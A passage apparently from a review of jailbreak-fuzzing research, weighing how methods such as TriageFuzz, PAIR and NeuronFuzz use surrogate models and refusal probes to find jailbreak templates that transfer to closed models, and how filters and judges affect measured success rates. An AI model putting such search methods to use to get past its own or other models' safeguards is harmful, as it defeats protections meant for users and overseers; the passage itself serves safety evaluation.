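| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 80.5% | 28.0% | 3.0% |

These targets are now old, and a single automated judge decided whether each attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because all the methods used the same judge. That is true only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on each method's responses. It may not, because TriageFuzz and PAIR, unlike GPTFuzzer, may change the request itself when they reword it.

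To justify using a surrogate, Chen and colleagues trained a refusal probe on each of several models and compared the scores on the same prompts. The rank correlations between models were often close to 0.90. But the prompts were a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, and any two good probes will agree on which is which. If both probes separate two equally large groups perfectly, the overall rank correlation is

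$$\rho = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\rho_w$$

where $\rho_w$ is the average correlation within the groups. Two probes that ordered the harmful prompts in completely unrelated ways would still reach 0.75, and an overall correlation of 0.90 would mean about 0.6 within the groups. That is still substantial agreement, though not about different versions of one request.

The team also compared the main pattern of variation among harmful prompts across models and found it very similar. However, the method as described doesn't subtract the average hidden state first. Hidden states for similar prompts tend to have a lot in common, so unless the team's normalisation removes this shared part, the "main pattern" may be little more than a constant, which would look similar in any two models.

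TriageFuzz's own results are better evidence that the surrogate's estimates help, because success grew more slowly when the fuzzer chose at random which words to change. Replacing the surrogate with Qwen2-7B or Mistral-7B usually changed the success rate by only two to four points. For NeuronFuzz, by contrast, success on DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranged from 14% to 57% depending on the choice of sources. TriageFuzz's surrogate has the easier task. Most models can probably identify the alarming words in a short request, and TriageFuzz can recover from a poor estimate because it also uses the target's responses. NeuronFuzz relies on its surrogate alone to guide the whole search.

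### What a closed model's responses can confirm

Low alarm scores on a surrogate are only a reason to try a template on the target. To confirm a success, the tester has to judge the target's response, and that judgment can be wrong. The response also gives little information about why an attempt failed.

Deployed systems often add filters around the model. When Wang and colleagues put a guard model in front of Llama-3-8B, AGILE's success fell from 76% to 59% although the model itself hadn't changed. A tester outside the system sees only the product of two probabilities:

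$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{passes the filters}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{passes})$$

A success rate of 20% could mean that 80% of prompts pass the filters and the model complies with a quarter of them, or that a quarter pass and the model complies with 80%. In the second case the model itself is much weaker at refusing, and anyone who runs it without the filters will be exposed. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards on a released model can hide dangerous capabilities from an evaluator. They add that rate limits may prevent testers from collecting enough results for reliable statistics.

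Developers also update their models and filters. When a template stops working, the cause may be a new filter or a retrained model, and the tester usually can't tell which. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the tested version after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

Failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. If the team had tried only the three-source templates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have looked fairly safe at 14%, but the best pair reached 57% on the same model. PAIR shows a similar gap. In Wang and colleagues' study, prompts that PAIR developed on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 4.0% of requests to Claude-3.5-Sonnet. When Chen and colleagues let PAIR query Claude-3.5-Sonnet directly and adapt to its refusals, it reached 28.0% within 25 queries. The two studies used different judges, which could explain part of the difference.

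A template that fails on 100 independently chosen requests could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Its failure is also not evidence about templates that the surrogate never led the tester to try.

Xu and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much access to the target helps. When they searched directly on Gemma-4-E4B, at least one of five shared templates succeeded on 82% of requests. Templates from the two surrogates reached 70.4% on the same model, after a search eight times as long. The transferred templates reached more than 98% on DeepSeek-R1-14B and Gemma-3-4B, so direct access could add less than two percentage points there. They reached 28.6% on Grok-4.5, and only a tester who can read that model's activations could find out how much higher the rate would be with a direct search.
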